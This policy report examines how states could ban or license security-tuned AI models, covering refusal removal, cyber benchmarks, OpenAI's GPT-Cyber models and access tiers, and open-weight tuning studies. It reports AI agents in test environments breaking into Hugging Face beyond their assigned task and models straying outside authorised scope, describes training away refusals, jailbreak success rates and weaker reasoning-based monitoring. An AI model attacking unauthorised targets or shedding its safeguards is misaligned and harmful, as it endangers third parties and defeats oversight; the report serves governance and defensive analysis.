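# International limits on security-tuned versions of general-purpose AI models

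## What a security-tuned model is and what an agreement would restrict

A security-tuned model is a general-purpose AI model that someone has trained further for cybersecurity work, either defensive or offensive. For example, OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from its general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol and announced it in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), saying that it refuses fewer hacking requests and performs better on some hacking tasks. Its intended users look for software flaws to get them fixed. People who look for flaws to break in would want the same model, which is why a ban or a licence is worth considering. Whether states could agree on either depends on exactly what it would restrict, which depends on how such models are made.

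### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A general-purpose model is a very large network of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, software feeds the model an example, measures the error in its output and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this across billions or trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The finished weights are stored in a file, and whoever holds the file can run the model and change it.

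One way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. The trainer can give the model worked examples to imitate, or set it tasks and reward successful attempts, which makes the behavior that led to them more likely in future. The second method is called reinforcement learning. The model the trainer starts from is called the base model, though engineers also use that term more narrowly for a model that has only been through its first stage of training. Fine-tuning is cheap compared with the initial training because the base model already contains nearly everything it learned then.

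Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model only through a service. Bengio and colleagues list several levels of access in between, including access through an app, through a programming interface, and to fine-tuning through such an interface. With fine-tuning access, the customer sends in data and the company trains the model on its own machines and keeps the weights, so a customer can have a closed model modified without ever possessing it.

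The operator of a closed model can monitor what customers do, block requests and cut off access. Publishing the weights permanently removes these controls, because nobody can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed models.

### Refusing less and hacking better

Developers train their models to decline some requests, including many about hacking. "Cyber fine-tuning" can therefore mean either of two changes, which people often conflate. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes anti-refusal training from domain-specific capability training. Anti-refusal training, or refusal removal, makes a model comply with requests it was trained to decline. Capability training makes it better at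 the task itself, in this case finding and exploiting software flaws.

Suppose a base model receives 100 requests to write an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised control or access. The model declines 90 of the requests, attempts 10 and succeeds at 2. Fine-tuning could increase the number of requests it attempts, the share of attempts that succeed, or both.

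| Version of the invented model | Requests attempted | Success rate | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| After refusal removal only | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| After capability training only | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| After both | 100 | 60% | 60 |

The numbers are made up, and they assume that the declined requests are no harder than the others. The multiplication still applies to real models. Refusals block the use of skill the model already has, so the better the base model, the more its user gains from removing them. A rule written only in terms of skill would allow the version with its refusals removed, because that version is no better at hacking than the base model, even though it provides ten times as many exploits. The version with capability training alone can also cause harm, since a user may get past its refusals by disguising the request.

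Refusal and skill also vary independently in actual models. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into disallowed hacking help, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra is also much better at hacking. Wallace and colleagues found they could train away a model's refusals without damaging its abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that people already circulate open-weight models tuned to disable safeguards.

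Intent complicates capability training further. Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for benign security work can also give it harmful skills. A developer who trains a model to find bugs so that they can be fixed has also, without meaning to, trained it to find bugs for attackers.

### What the tests measure

Claims that a model hacks well or badly rest on tests, and these differ greatly in how much of a real attack they contain.

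Capture-the-flag puzzles are the oldest kind of test. The model gets a small program or server with deliberate flaws and must exploit them to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Human hackers compete at the same puzzles, at levels from high school to professional. But each puzzle tests a narrow skill under simplified conditions, and *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that such puzzles often miss the complexity of real software.

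Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, CyberGym, consists of 1,507 flaws that developers had already found and repaired in 188 real software projects. The model gets a written description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. A program then runs the input on both versions of the code. The input must crash the old version but not the repaired one, so a crash from an unrelated bug doesn't count. Wang and colleagues cite one estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. CyberGym covers only memory-handling errors, mainly in programs written in C and C++, and turning a crash into a break-in takes further work.

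*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write a working exploit when given an input that already triggers a flaw. The 898 cases come from ordinary programs, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. To succeed, the model must retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second AI agent then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one. In May 2026, with standard defences switched off and two hours per case, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 157 cases, or about 17%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported 42.4% for the OpenAI model, though perhaps under different conditions.

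A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes a range named The Last Ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The range had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models beat the hardest one in every completed run, although it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

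A limit based on a test score would mean little unless it also specified how much computing power the model could use during the attempt. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on ranges rose steadily each time this computing power was multiplied, with no sign of a plateau. The ExploitGym and Zero Energy results come from models with their safeguards off, so they measure skill but not refusals. To measure refusals, a tester has to send the model forbidden requests and count how many it declines.

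The tests can also serve as training material. A computer can check whether the flag is right or the old version crashed, and that check can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues trained a model this way on capture-the-flag puzzles. An agreement could hardly outlaw collections of hacking tasks for training while relying on the same collections for inspection.

### What an agreement would have to specify

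"Ban security-tuned models" leaves open which thing or act the parties would give up. There are at least five candidates.

An agreement could forbid anyone to hold or transfer the model's weights. It could also restrict training, making fine-tuning itself an offence even if the result never leaves the developer's computers. Restricting training would cover secret projects, at least in principle. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that the most dangerous modifications, which remove safeguards, take so little computing power that they would fall below any threshold for a significant modification.

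Release is easier to detect because it is public. A rule on release would have to apply before publication, since a release cannot be undone, and to make sense it would also have to cover models that nobody has tuned yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. By that reasoning, publishing a strong base model is close to publishing its security-tuned versions, though someone would still have to do the tuning.

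Restricting access means limiting who may use a closed model through its developer's service. Some developers already run trusted access schemes, which give a less restricted model only to vetted users, and an agreement could make such vetting compulsory. It would also have to cover fine-tuning access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that a policy aimed only at the distribution of weights does not fix the underlying weakness, because customers can fine-tune many closed models as well. Finally, an agreement could restrict use. Most countries already punish unauthorised intrusion, so such a rule would change little for private individuals and would mostly constrain governments.

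An agreement could either ban security-tuned models or license them. A ban is simpler to state, but it would take the models away from defenders too. A licence allows named parties to do a specified thing under conditions, so it needs an authority that can grant it, check the conditions and withdraw it. Licensing suits closed models fairly well, because the operator can end a customer's access the same day. For an open-weight model, a licence can govern the decision to publish but very little after that.

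The parties would also have to decide whom the rule binds. Treaties bind states, which must then pass laws that bind companies and individuals. With open-weight models, one firm may publish the base model, someone else may remove its refusals, and a third person may run the result. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible for harmful modifications of this kind. State agencies are a difficult case. If intelligence services and armed forces are exempt, the agreement is a common policy on private actors, which might still be worth having. If they are covered, it is closer to arms control, and each government has to trust that its rivals' hackers are complying.

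### Why the line is hard to draw

Even if the parties settle all that, they still need a definition of "security-tuned", which is hard to write because the same work can serve attack or defence. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do, and testers need to be able to write exploits to do this well. Wang and colleagues note in the ExploitGym study that working exploits help defenders judge how severe a flaw is, decide what to patch first and check that protections hold. An attacker needs the same exploits. The difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, and no test of the model can detect that.

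AI companies have run into a version of this problem in their own safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, compares several ways of setting a threshold. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest to measure, but more of it does not always mean more risk. Risk estimates address the actual concern but are hard to make reliably. Most companies have settled on capability thresholds, such as whether a model gives an unskilled attacker "significant" help, though the Forum concedes that nobody has defined "significant". A company can use an undefined term because it applies its own judgement to its own models, but governments that distrust each other would be likely to argue over what it meant.

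A security-tuned model could be defined as one that hacks markedly better or refuses markedly less than its base model. This works tolerably for refusals but less well for skill, because general-purpose models are becoming good hackers without any special tuning. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several open-weight models an hour per task on CyberGym. Kimi K2.7, a general-purpose model, solved 51.7%, which was 6.4 percentage points less than the smaller model they had tuned for such tasks. AISI also finds that its estimates of hacking ability fit the trend in software engineering measured by METR, a nonprofit research group, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

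Skill at coding does not automatically carry over to security work. When Wang and colleagues tested models specialised for repairing ordinary software bugs on CyberGym in 2025, none solved more than 2% of the cases. Security skill seems to come with the broad abilities of strong models: following a program through thousands of files, predicting what it will do, and learning from failed attempts. No developer will give up those abilities, because customers pay for them.

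Drafters could define a security-tuned model by how much better it hacks than its base model, or by a fixed level of hacking skill. The first definition exempts a base model that is already very good at hacking, but covers a mediocre one that someone has slightly improved. The second avoids that problem, but it would also cover the leading general-purpose models, so governments would have to accept much broader limits.

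## OpenAI's GPT-Cyber models

OpenAI released four security-tuned models between April and November 2026, each made from a general-purpose model that it also offers. They can be used to test both possible definitions of a security-tuned model, one based on improvement over the base model and the other on a fixed level of skill. OpenAI also decides who may use the models, under conditions that resemble a licence.

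### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released the first model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April, a week after its rival Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 that declines fewer legitimate security tasks. It could also reverse-engineer binaries, working out what a program does from its compiled file without the source code. OpenAI presented it as a tool for verified defenders in general, not only a few large companies.

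OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a preview in May and as a full version for verified defenders in June. According to Tokenfeed's account of OpenAI's description, the preview was no more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5 but refused fewer requests. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write working exploits for known flaws. Customers in a middle tier could get the exploit with documentation, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also ran the attack and took over a test server. The June version also scored higher on tests of skill. A definition based on skill would have exempted the May model and covered the June one, although both had the same name.

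In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training for a few specialised tasks. These included finding zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, and developing exploit chains, in which each exploit opens the way for the next. The Hacker News (2026) names ten companies that received the model, including Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and IBM.

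GPT-6 Cyber, made from GPT-6 Astra, followed on 5 November. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, connects its design to an accident in July, when AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task that OpenAI had set them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to work only on targets that a researcher has authorised, and built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot to check whether it does. The test gives the model a difficult assignment, surrounded by other services that are deliberately easy to break into, and counts any attack on those services as a violation.

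Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its assigned scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions added, OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. This is a large improvement for agents that stray on their own, but it does much less to stop a dishonest customer, because the customer sets the scope.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Customers reach these models through Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme, whose application form is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Since August the programme has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model such as Sol with fewer restrictions, for work like reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red gives access to the GPT-Cyber models and is meant for people whose authorised work includes writing exploits or attacking a client's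 systems to test them.

OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, limits them to approved uses, monitors their activity and requires legal attestations (formal statements they can be held to). It set 1 September 2026 as the date from which every individual account would need a hardware security key, a physical device that stops anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, organisations in the Red tier must manage staff logins through a central system with a second proof of identity. They also need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Riley adds that requests to that model through the programming interface must by default come from approved networks.

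Most of these conditions establish who the customer is and keep everyone else out of the account, so they should work well against impostors and account thieves. OpenAI has to rely on monitoring or fear of legal trouble to deal with misuse by approved customers. It vets the person asking because it usually cannot tell from a request whether the target's owner has agreed to the attack.

In its August announcement, OpenAI recommends some protections without making them conditions of access. It strongly encourages customers who use Codex, its coding agent, to turn on a mode that reviews risky actions before they run. It also recommends keeping security work away from the open internet and from sensitive live systems.

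Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra and may have the same weakness, although OpenAI can still read users' requests and the model's answers.

### The effect on refusals

OpenAI measured refusals with an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The score is the share of requests the model responds to. The requests involve advanced work such as developing exploit chains, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a system.

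| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Out of 1,000 such requests, Sol would respond to 15 and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 950, about 63 times as many.

The Blue tier makes almost no difference in this test because it removes only the safeguards that OpenAI runs around the model to screen requests. Sol has also learned in training to decline some requests, and without the screening it still declines nearly everything in the test. Training therefore accounts for most of the refusals, and OpenAI had to train the model further to change that. A company can remove the outer safeguards for a customer without training anything, so a rule against fine-tuning in an international agreement would not cover that change. Trained refusals are harder for a customer to remove, at least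 while the company keeps the weights.

One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a macOS program that bypasses the prompts protecting Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Websites use cookies to recognise people who have already logged in, so a thief could use stolen ones to enter their accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and Sol, both with and without Blue, declined.

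The test counts responses, whether or not the resulting exploit would work. OpenAI also designed it to show how far refusals had fallen, so it probably leans towards requests that the ordinary model declines. Sol's 1.5% does not mean that it refuses nearly all security work, since offering it to defenders through Blue would then make little sense.

### The effect on skill

The gains in skill are much smaller. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* and The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* give OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber and its base model. One of the tests, SEC-bench Pro, covers longer searches for flaws and for inputs that demonstrate them.

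| Test | Security-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | GPT-5.5: 81.8% |
| SEC-bench Pro | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 69.8% | GPT-5.5: 63.1% |
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 39.5% | GPT-5.5: 25.95% |

The clearest gain was on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded about 1.5 times as often as its base model. On CyberGym, it scored 3.8 percentage points higher than its base model and 1.8 points higher than Claude Mythos 5, which scored 83.8%.

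ExploitGym scores from different months are hard to compare. TrustList gives 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber but 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is lower than the 39.5% GPT-5.5-Cyber scored in June. Yet OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber beats GPT-5.5-Cyber on this test. The scores probably conflict with that claim because OpenAI had switched to a new internal version of the test by August.

GPT-6 Cyber may be only slightly better than its base model. OpenAI says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an AI security lab named in the model's system card (the document describing its tests and risks), found the two broadly comparable, though GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Riley reports both views and adds that neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges.

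GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than its base model on two tests. In one, the model had to search a software project for flaws, demonstrate them and write a report. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points there because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

In the other test, ExploitBench, the model has to turn a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a full exploit. It gets less information about the flaw than in ExploitGym, and more of the software's defences stay on. With the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol did best and used fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When OpenAI allowed 600 turns, the gap between the two models narrowed.

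These results make the relative definition hard to apply. GPT-5.6-Cyber does better than its base model on ExploitGym and worse on ExploitBench. Parties to an agreement would have to name the tests in advance, and a developer wanting to avoid the rule would argue for the tests on which its model had gained least. The parties would also have to decide how long a model may work on each test. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer than Sol and uses more tokens, so part of its lead on some tests may come from extra computing.

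OpenAI's Cyber models have found flaws in real software, but these results do not show how much the tuning added, because OpenAI has not reported what Sol or Astra would have found in the same code with the same effort. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could chain together to escape one of its protective barriers. It also found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical flaws in a database, and more than 400 flaws in an operating system kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges. An early search of Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity.

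GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, has found real flaws without security tuning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it discovered a flaw on an up-to-date mobile device that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Astra reverse-engineered the relevant parts of the system and tried the exploit on databases of its own before using it on the target message.

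### The general models without safeguards

AISI's December results, in which both Astra models beat its hardest cyber range, are the best evidence of what a rule on the tuned versions would miss. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the range, called Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

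| General-purpose model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In one run GPT-6.2 Astra needed only 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because a setup error gave the models extra starting access and there were no active defenders. AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack with the released model.

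All three models are general-purpose, so a rule on security-tuned models would not cover any of them. The move from Sol to Astra also seems to have added more skill than the tuning did. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, Irregular measured an average success rate of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, where the tuned GPT-5.6-Cyber had scored lower than Sol.

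OpenAI's own risk ratings support the same conclusion. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy first published in December 2023, grades models by how much dangerous capability they have. OpenAI rated Sol High for cybersecurity, one level below the top grade, Critical. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber was also rated High. Astra was rated Critical. From September, a rule limited to tuned versions would therefore have restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber but not the more dangerous Astra.

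Such a rule would still do some good, because it would take away GPT-6 Cyber, the version built for offensive-style work. Most customers could then use Astra only through OpenAI's service, with its refusals in place. But about one in twelve attempts to trick Astra got past those refusals in OpenAI's tests, and an attacker can try more than once. OpenAI tries to make this harder by refusing a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

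The rule would not constrain people who control the model itself. OpenAI can switch off Astra's safeguards, as it did for AISI. Someone who stole the weights would bypass the outer screening and could train away the remaining refusals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own test environments, where Daybreak's conditions for customers do not apply.

A better rule might cover any access to a highly capable model with reduced safeguards, whether or not anyone has tuned it. It would apply to Red, to Blue, and to a developer's internal use. Governments would need an exemption for testers such as AISI and would still have to agree on what "highly capable" means, but they would no longer have to prove that a model had received special training.

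### OpenAI as a licensing authority

Daybreak already works much like a licence. An applicant asks for permission, and OpenAI can refuse it, limit it to certain uses and attach conditions. OpenAI also makes the models and sells access to them. It charges $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Cyber, according to TrustList, well above its prices for the general GPT-6 models. OpenAI loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away, though it could lose far more if an approved customer carried out a serious attack.

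The US government has some influence over OpenAI's cyber models. CyberMaterial reported in June that OpenAI was in continuing talks with the government about GPT-5.5-Cyber's capabilities and future releases. These talks leave the decision with OpenAI, unlike the licence requirement the government imposed on two of Anthropic's models. Other countries have even less influence, though attackers could use the same models against their networks.

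So far OpenAI has tended to widen access. About 30 partners had GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. In November, OpenAI began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to every customer in the Red tier. It gave GPT-6 Cyber to a smaller group first and plans to extend it to the whole tier within weeks. OpenAI argues that defenders have less and less time before attackers use AI at scale. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, the firm that helped build AISI's range, says that GPT-5.6-Cyber needed less than a day for work that earlier models had failed to do in weeks of on-and-off attempts. A public authority might also find these reasons convincing, but it could weigh them against the risk to people who are not OpenAI's customers.

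OpenAI's competitors run their own access schemes. Riley reports that in September Google offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, and that in October Anthropic reorganised its programme into three tiers. Each company sets its own conditions, so an applicant rejected by one can try another. An agreement could improve on this with fairly little effort by setting minimum conditions and having companies tell each other whom they have removed for misuse.

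Because its models are closed, OpenAI can close an account, tighten its limits or withdraw a model from everyone, as it will do with the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview on 1 February 2027. It cannot take back an exploit that a customer has saved or a customer's knowledge of an unpatched flaw. The August announcement does not list grounds for removing a customer or describe an appeal procedure. A public licence would normally have both, partly to protect honest researchers from arbitrary decisions.

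Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's claims about its models. Anyone can send the public version of Astra a forbidden request and see whether it refuses. Testing GPT-6 Cyber requires OpenAI's approval, so only invited evaluators such as Irregular can test it independently. The completion test that produced the 95% result is internal, so others cannot repeat it on the same requests.

Inspectors can check much less about the licensing. Model tests cannot show whether OpenAI turns away suspicious applicants or how quickly it notices misuse. An inspector would need the customer list, the monitoring records and the reasons for closing accounts to judge this. Security firms may not want a foreign inspector to read those records, which could reveal unpatched flaws in their clients' systems. A foreign government would also want to know whether American intelligence agencies get the same models on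 easier terms.

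## Training open models for hacking: gpt-oss and OpenAegis

OpenAI can refuse customers access to its GPT-Cyber models, but anyone with the hardware and the training data can tune an open-weight model. How much this should worry governments depends partly on how much skill the tuning adds. Two detailed studies reached nearly opposite results. In August 2025 OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack, and the training added almost no skill. A year later, researchers at Beihang University in Beijing and elsewhere nearly doubled an open model's score on CyberGym.

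### OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss

OpenAI ran its study before releasing gpt-oss, to estimate what a determined attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with skilled engineers, a collection of hacking tasks and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. The researchers acted as the adversary and trained the model with the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

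The training tasks were 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly at high-school and university level. The model worked in a terminal with security tools installed and could browse the web, except for sites with solutions to the challenges. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and added five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In the medium one, the model had to exploit a series of flaws to move between several machines of an online shop.

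The tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High for cybersecurity. Every model scored 0% on the ranges unless the testers gave it hints.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why the tuning added little. Removing refusals could not raise the scores, because the original model had never refused the test tasks. Browsing hardly helped, because the tuned model did not try it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses that would hurt a model in any long computer task. The model misjudged how long its commands could run, misused its tools, neglected hints and gave up too soon on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this kind of work,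 so the researchers were not surprised that more practice on hacking puzzles made little difference.

The team observed the failures directly, but the link to earlier training is an interpretation. To test it, they would have needed to give the same hacking practice to a model without that earlier training.

They also had gpt-oss imitate successful solutions by a stronger internal model and let it choose among several possible next steps at each point, but neither method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

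OpenAI wanted to release the model and cited the study in its decision, so it had a reason to welcome a low result. It also had more experience with reinforcement learning than nearly any attacker would have, which makes the failure more informative. Wallace and colleagues concede, however, that their training set was small. It covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no previously unknown flaws from real software.

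### The OpenAegis result

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 397 billion weights, more than three times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and uses 17 billion of them at a time.

The team built training examples from real vulnerabilities, using public records and collections of flaws that developers had already repaired. For each flaw, they set up the same kind of automatic check that CyberGym uses. They also added examples of repairing flaws and answering security questions. GLM 5.2, a larger open-weight model, worked through the tasks using a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities. The team kept the solutions that passed the checks and trained Qwen to imitate them, using 256 GPUs, the chips that run most AI training. They named the resulting model OpenAegis.

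OpenAegis solved 58.1% of CyberGym, compared with 29.6% for Qwen 3.5. It also beat its teacher, GLM 5.2, which solved 43.3% under the same conditions, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7, which solved 51.7%.

Across all its attempts, OpenAegis compiled programs with a memory-error detector 1,795 times, compared with 155 for Qwen, its base model. It submitted five or more candidate answers in 2.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% for Qwen, so its higher score did not come from more guessing. OpenAegis had learned much of the procedure that GLM 5.2 had followed, although it never received the written version during the test.

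Part of the score depends on the software around the model, which summarised earlier work whenever the model's working memory was nearly full. Without the summaries, OpenAegis solved 52.1%. All four models had the same software, but the solutions used to train OpenAegis also contained such summaries, so it may have been better prepared to use them.

Yang and colleagues report no scores for OpenAegis on writing working exploits or attacking a network. Tests of those skills would measure its usefulness to an attacker better than CyberGym does.

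### Results from other teams

Several other teams tuned open models for security work in 2026. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of seven tuned three Qwen models and tested them on CyberGym. For *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 models to repair flaws, using a single GPU for each training run. Some of the team work at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

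| Study | Base model | Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen 3.6, 35 billion | CyberGym | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen 3.5, 122 billion | CyberGym | 29.1% | 50.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen 3.8, 27 billion | CyberGym | 54.5% | 63.2% |
| Lbath and colleagues | Gemma 4, 12 billion | Repairing flaws | 8.7% | 16.7% |
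| Lbath and colleagues | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Repairing flaws | 58.0% | 72.7% |

The teams used different time limits and software, so the change within a row means more than a comparison between studies. Still, OpenAI's result looks unusual in the table. The table also shows that budget is a poor predictor of improvement, since one team gained 14.7 points with a single GPU, while OpenAI assumed a budget in the millions and gained almost nothing.

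In the study by Li and colleagues, the weakest base model gained the most and the strongest gained the least. But the smallest Gemma model tested by Lbath and colleagues, which is not in the table, started at 6.0% and gained at most 4.7 points. They think it was too small to learn much of what its teacher could do. Tuning may therefore add most to a model that is capable enough to learn security work but has had little practice at it.

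### Why OpenAI gained so little

Nobody has trained gpt-oss on Yang and colleagues' examples or tested OpenAegis on OpenAI's professional challenges and ranges, either of which would settle this. But existing studies allow a partial test of four explanations: the strength of the base model, the training data, the use of a stronger teacher, and how closely the training resembled the test.

Qwen 3.5 is newer and larger than gpt-oss, so it may have been able to learn more. But size cannot be the main reason, because Li and colleagues got their largest gain from a model with only 35 billion parameters. What the base model has already learned seems to matter more, as Wallace and colleagues suggest.

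Lbath and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Before tuning, their 12-billion-parameter model checked whether its repair worked in only 20.7% of cases. Tuning raised this to 82.7%, while the success rate among the checked cases stayed flat, so the whole gain came from checking its repairs more often. The 31-billion-parameter model already checked its repairs in 92.7% of cases, and most of its improvement came from better repairs.

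This complicates OpenAI's explanation. If training on security tasks can fix bad working habits, one might expect it to have fixed those of gpt-oss too. Perhaps gpt-oss had already learned, in OpenAI's earlier training, whatever a model can learn about patience and planning from short puzzles. That guess would fit both studies.

OpenAegis learned from flaws in real projects rather than puzzles, and the amount of training data probably differed too. The amount can matter a great deal. Lbath and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter model scored 3.6% after training on 220 solutions, worse than with no tuning, and 16.0% after training on 880. But *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports gains of up to 9.9 points on hacking puzzles from only 486 verified solutions. A small set of puzzles can help some models, so the data alone does not explain why training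 on puzzles failed to help gpt-oss.

OpenAegis also learned from a teacher model, while gpt-oss learned mainly from its own attempts. Lbath and colleagues compared the two approaches using their largest model. Training on its own successful solutions raised its score from 58.0% to 64.7%, while training on solutions by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger closed model, raised it to 72.7%.

However, the teacher is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI also tried imitating a stronger model, and it did not help. And reinforcement learning sometimes works in this field. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) found that it added 5.8 and 9.7 points on two tests of security analysis. OpenAegis outscored its teacher, GLM 5.2, by 14.8 points. One likely reason is that OpenAegis was trained only on solutions that worked, while GLM 5.2's score also reflects its failures.

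The remaining explanation is that OpenAegis was trained on data very close to its test. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) state in *Mastermind* that CyberGym's cases come from two collections of repaired flaws, ARVO and OSS-Fuzz. Yang and colleagues took some of their training examples from the same two collections and do not report removing flaws that also appear in CyberGym, so OpenAegis may have been trained on some of the test cases. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training on 260 CyberGym cases and testing on 200 others.

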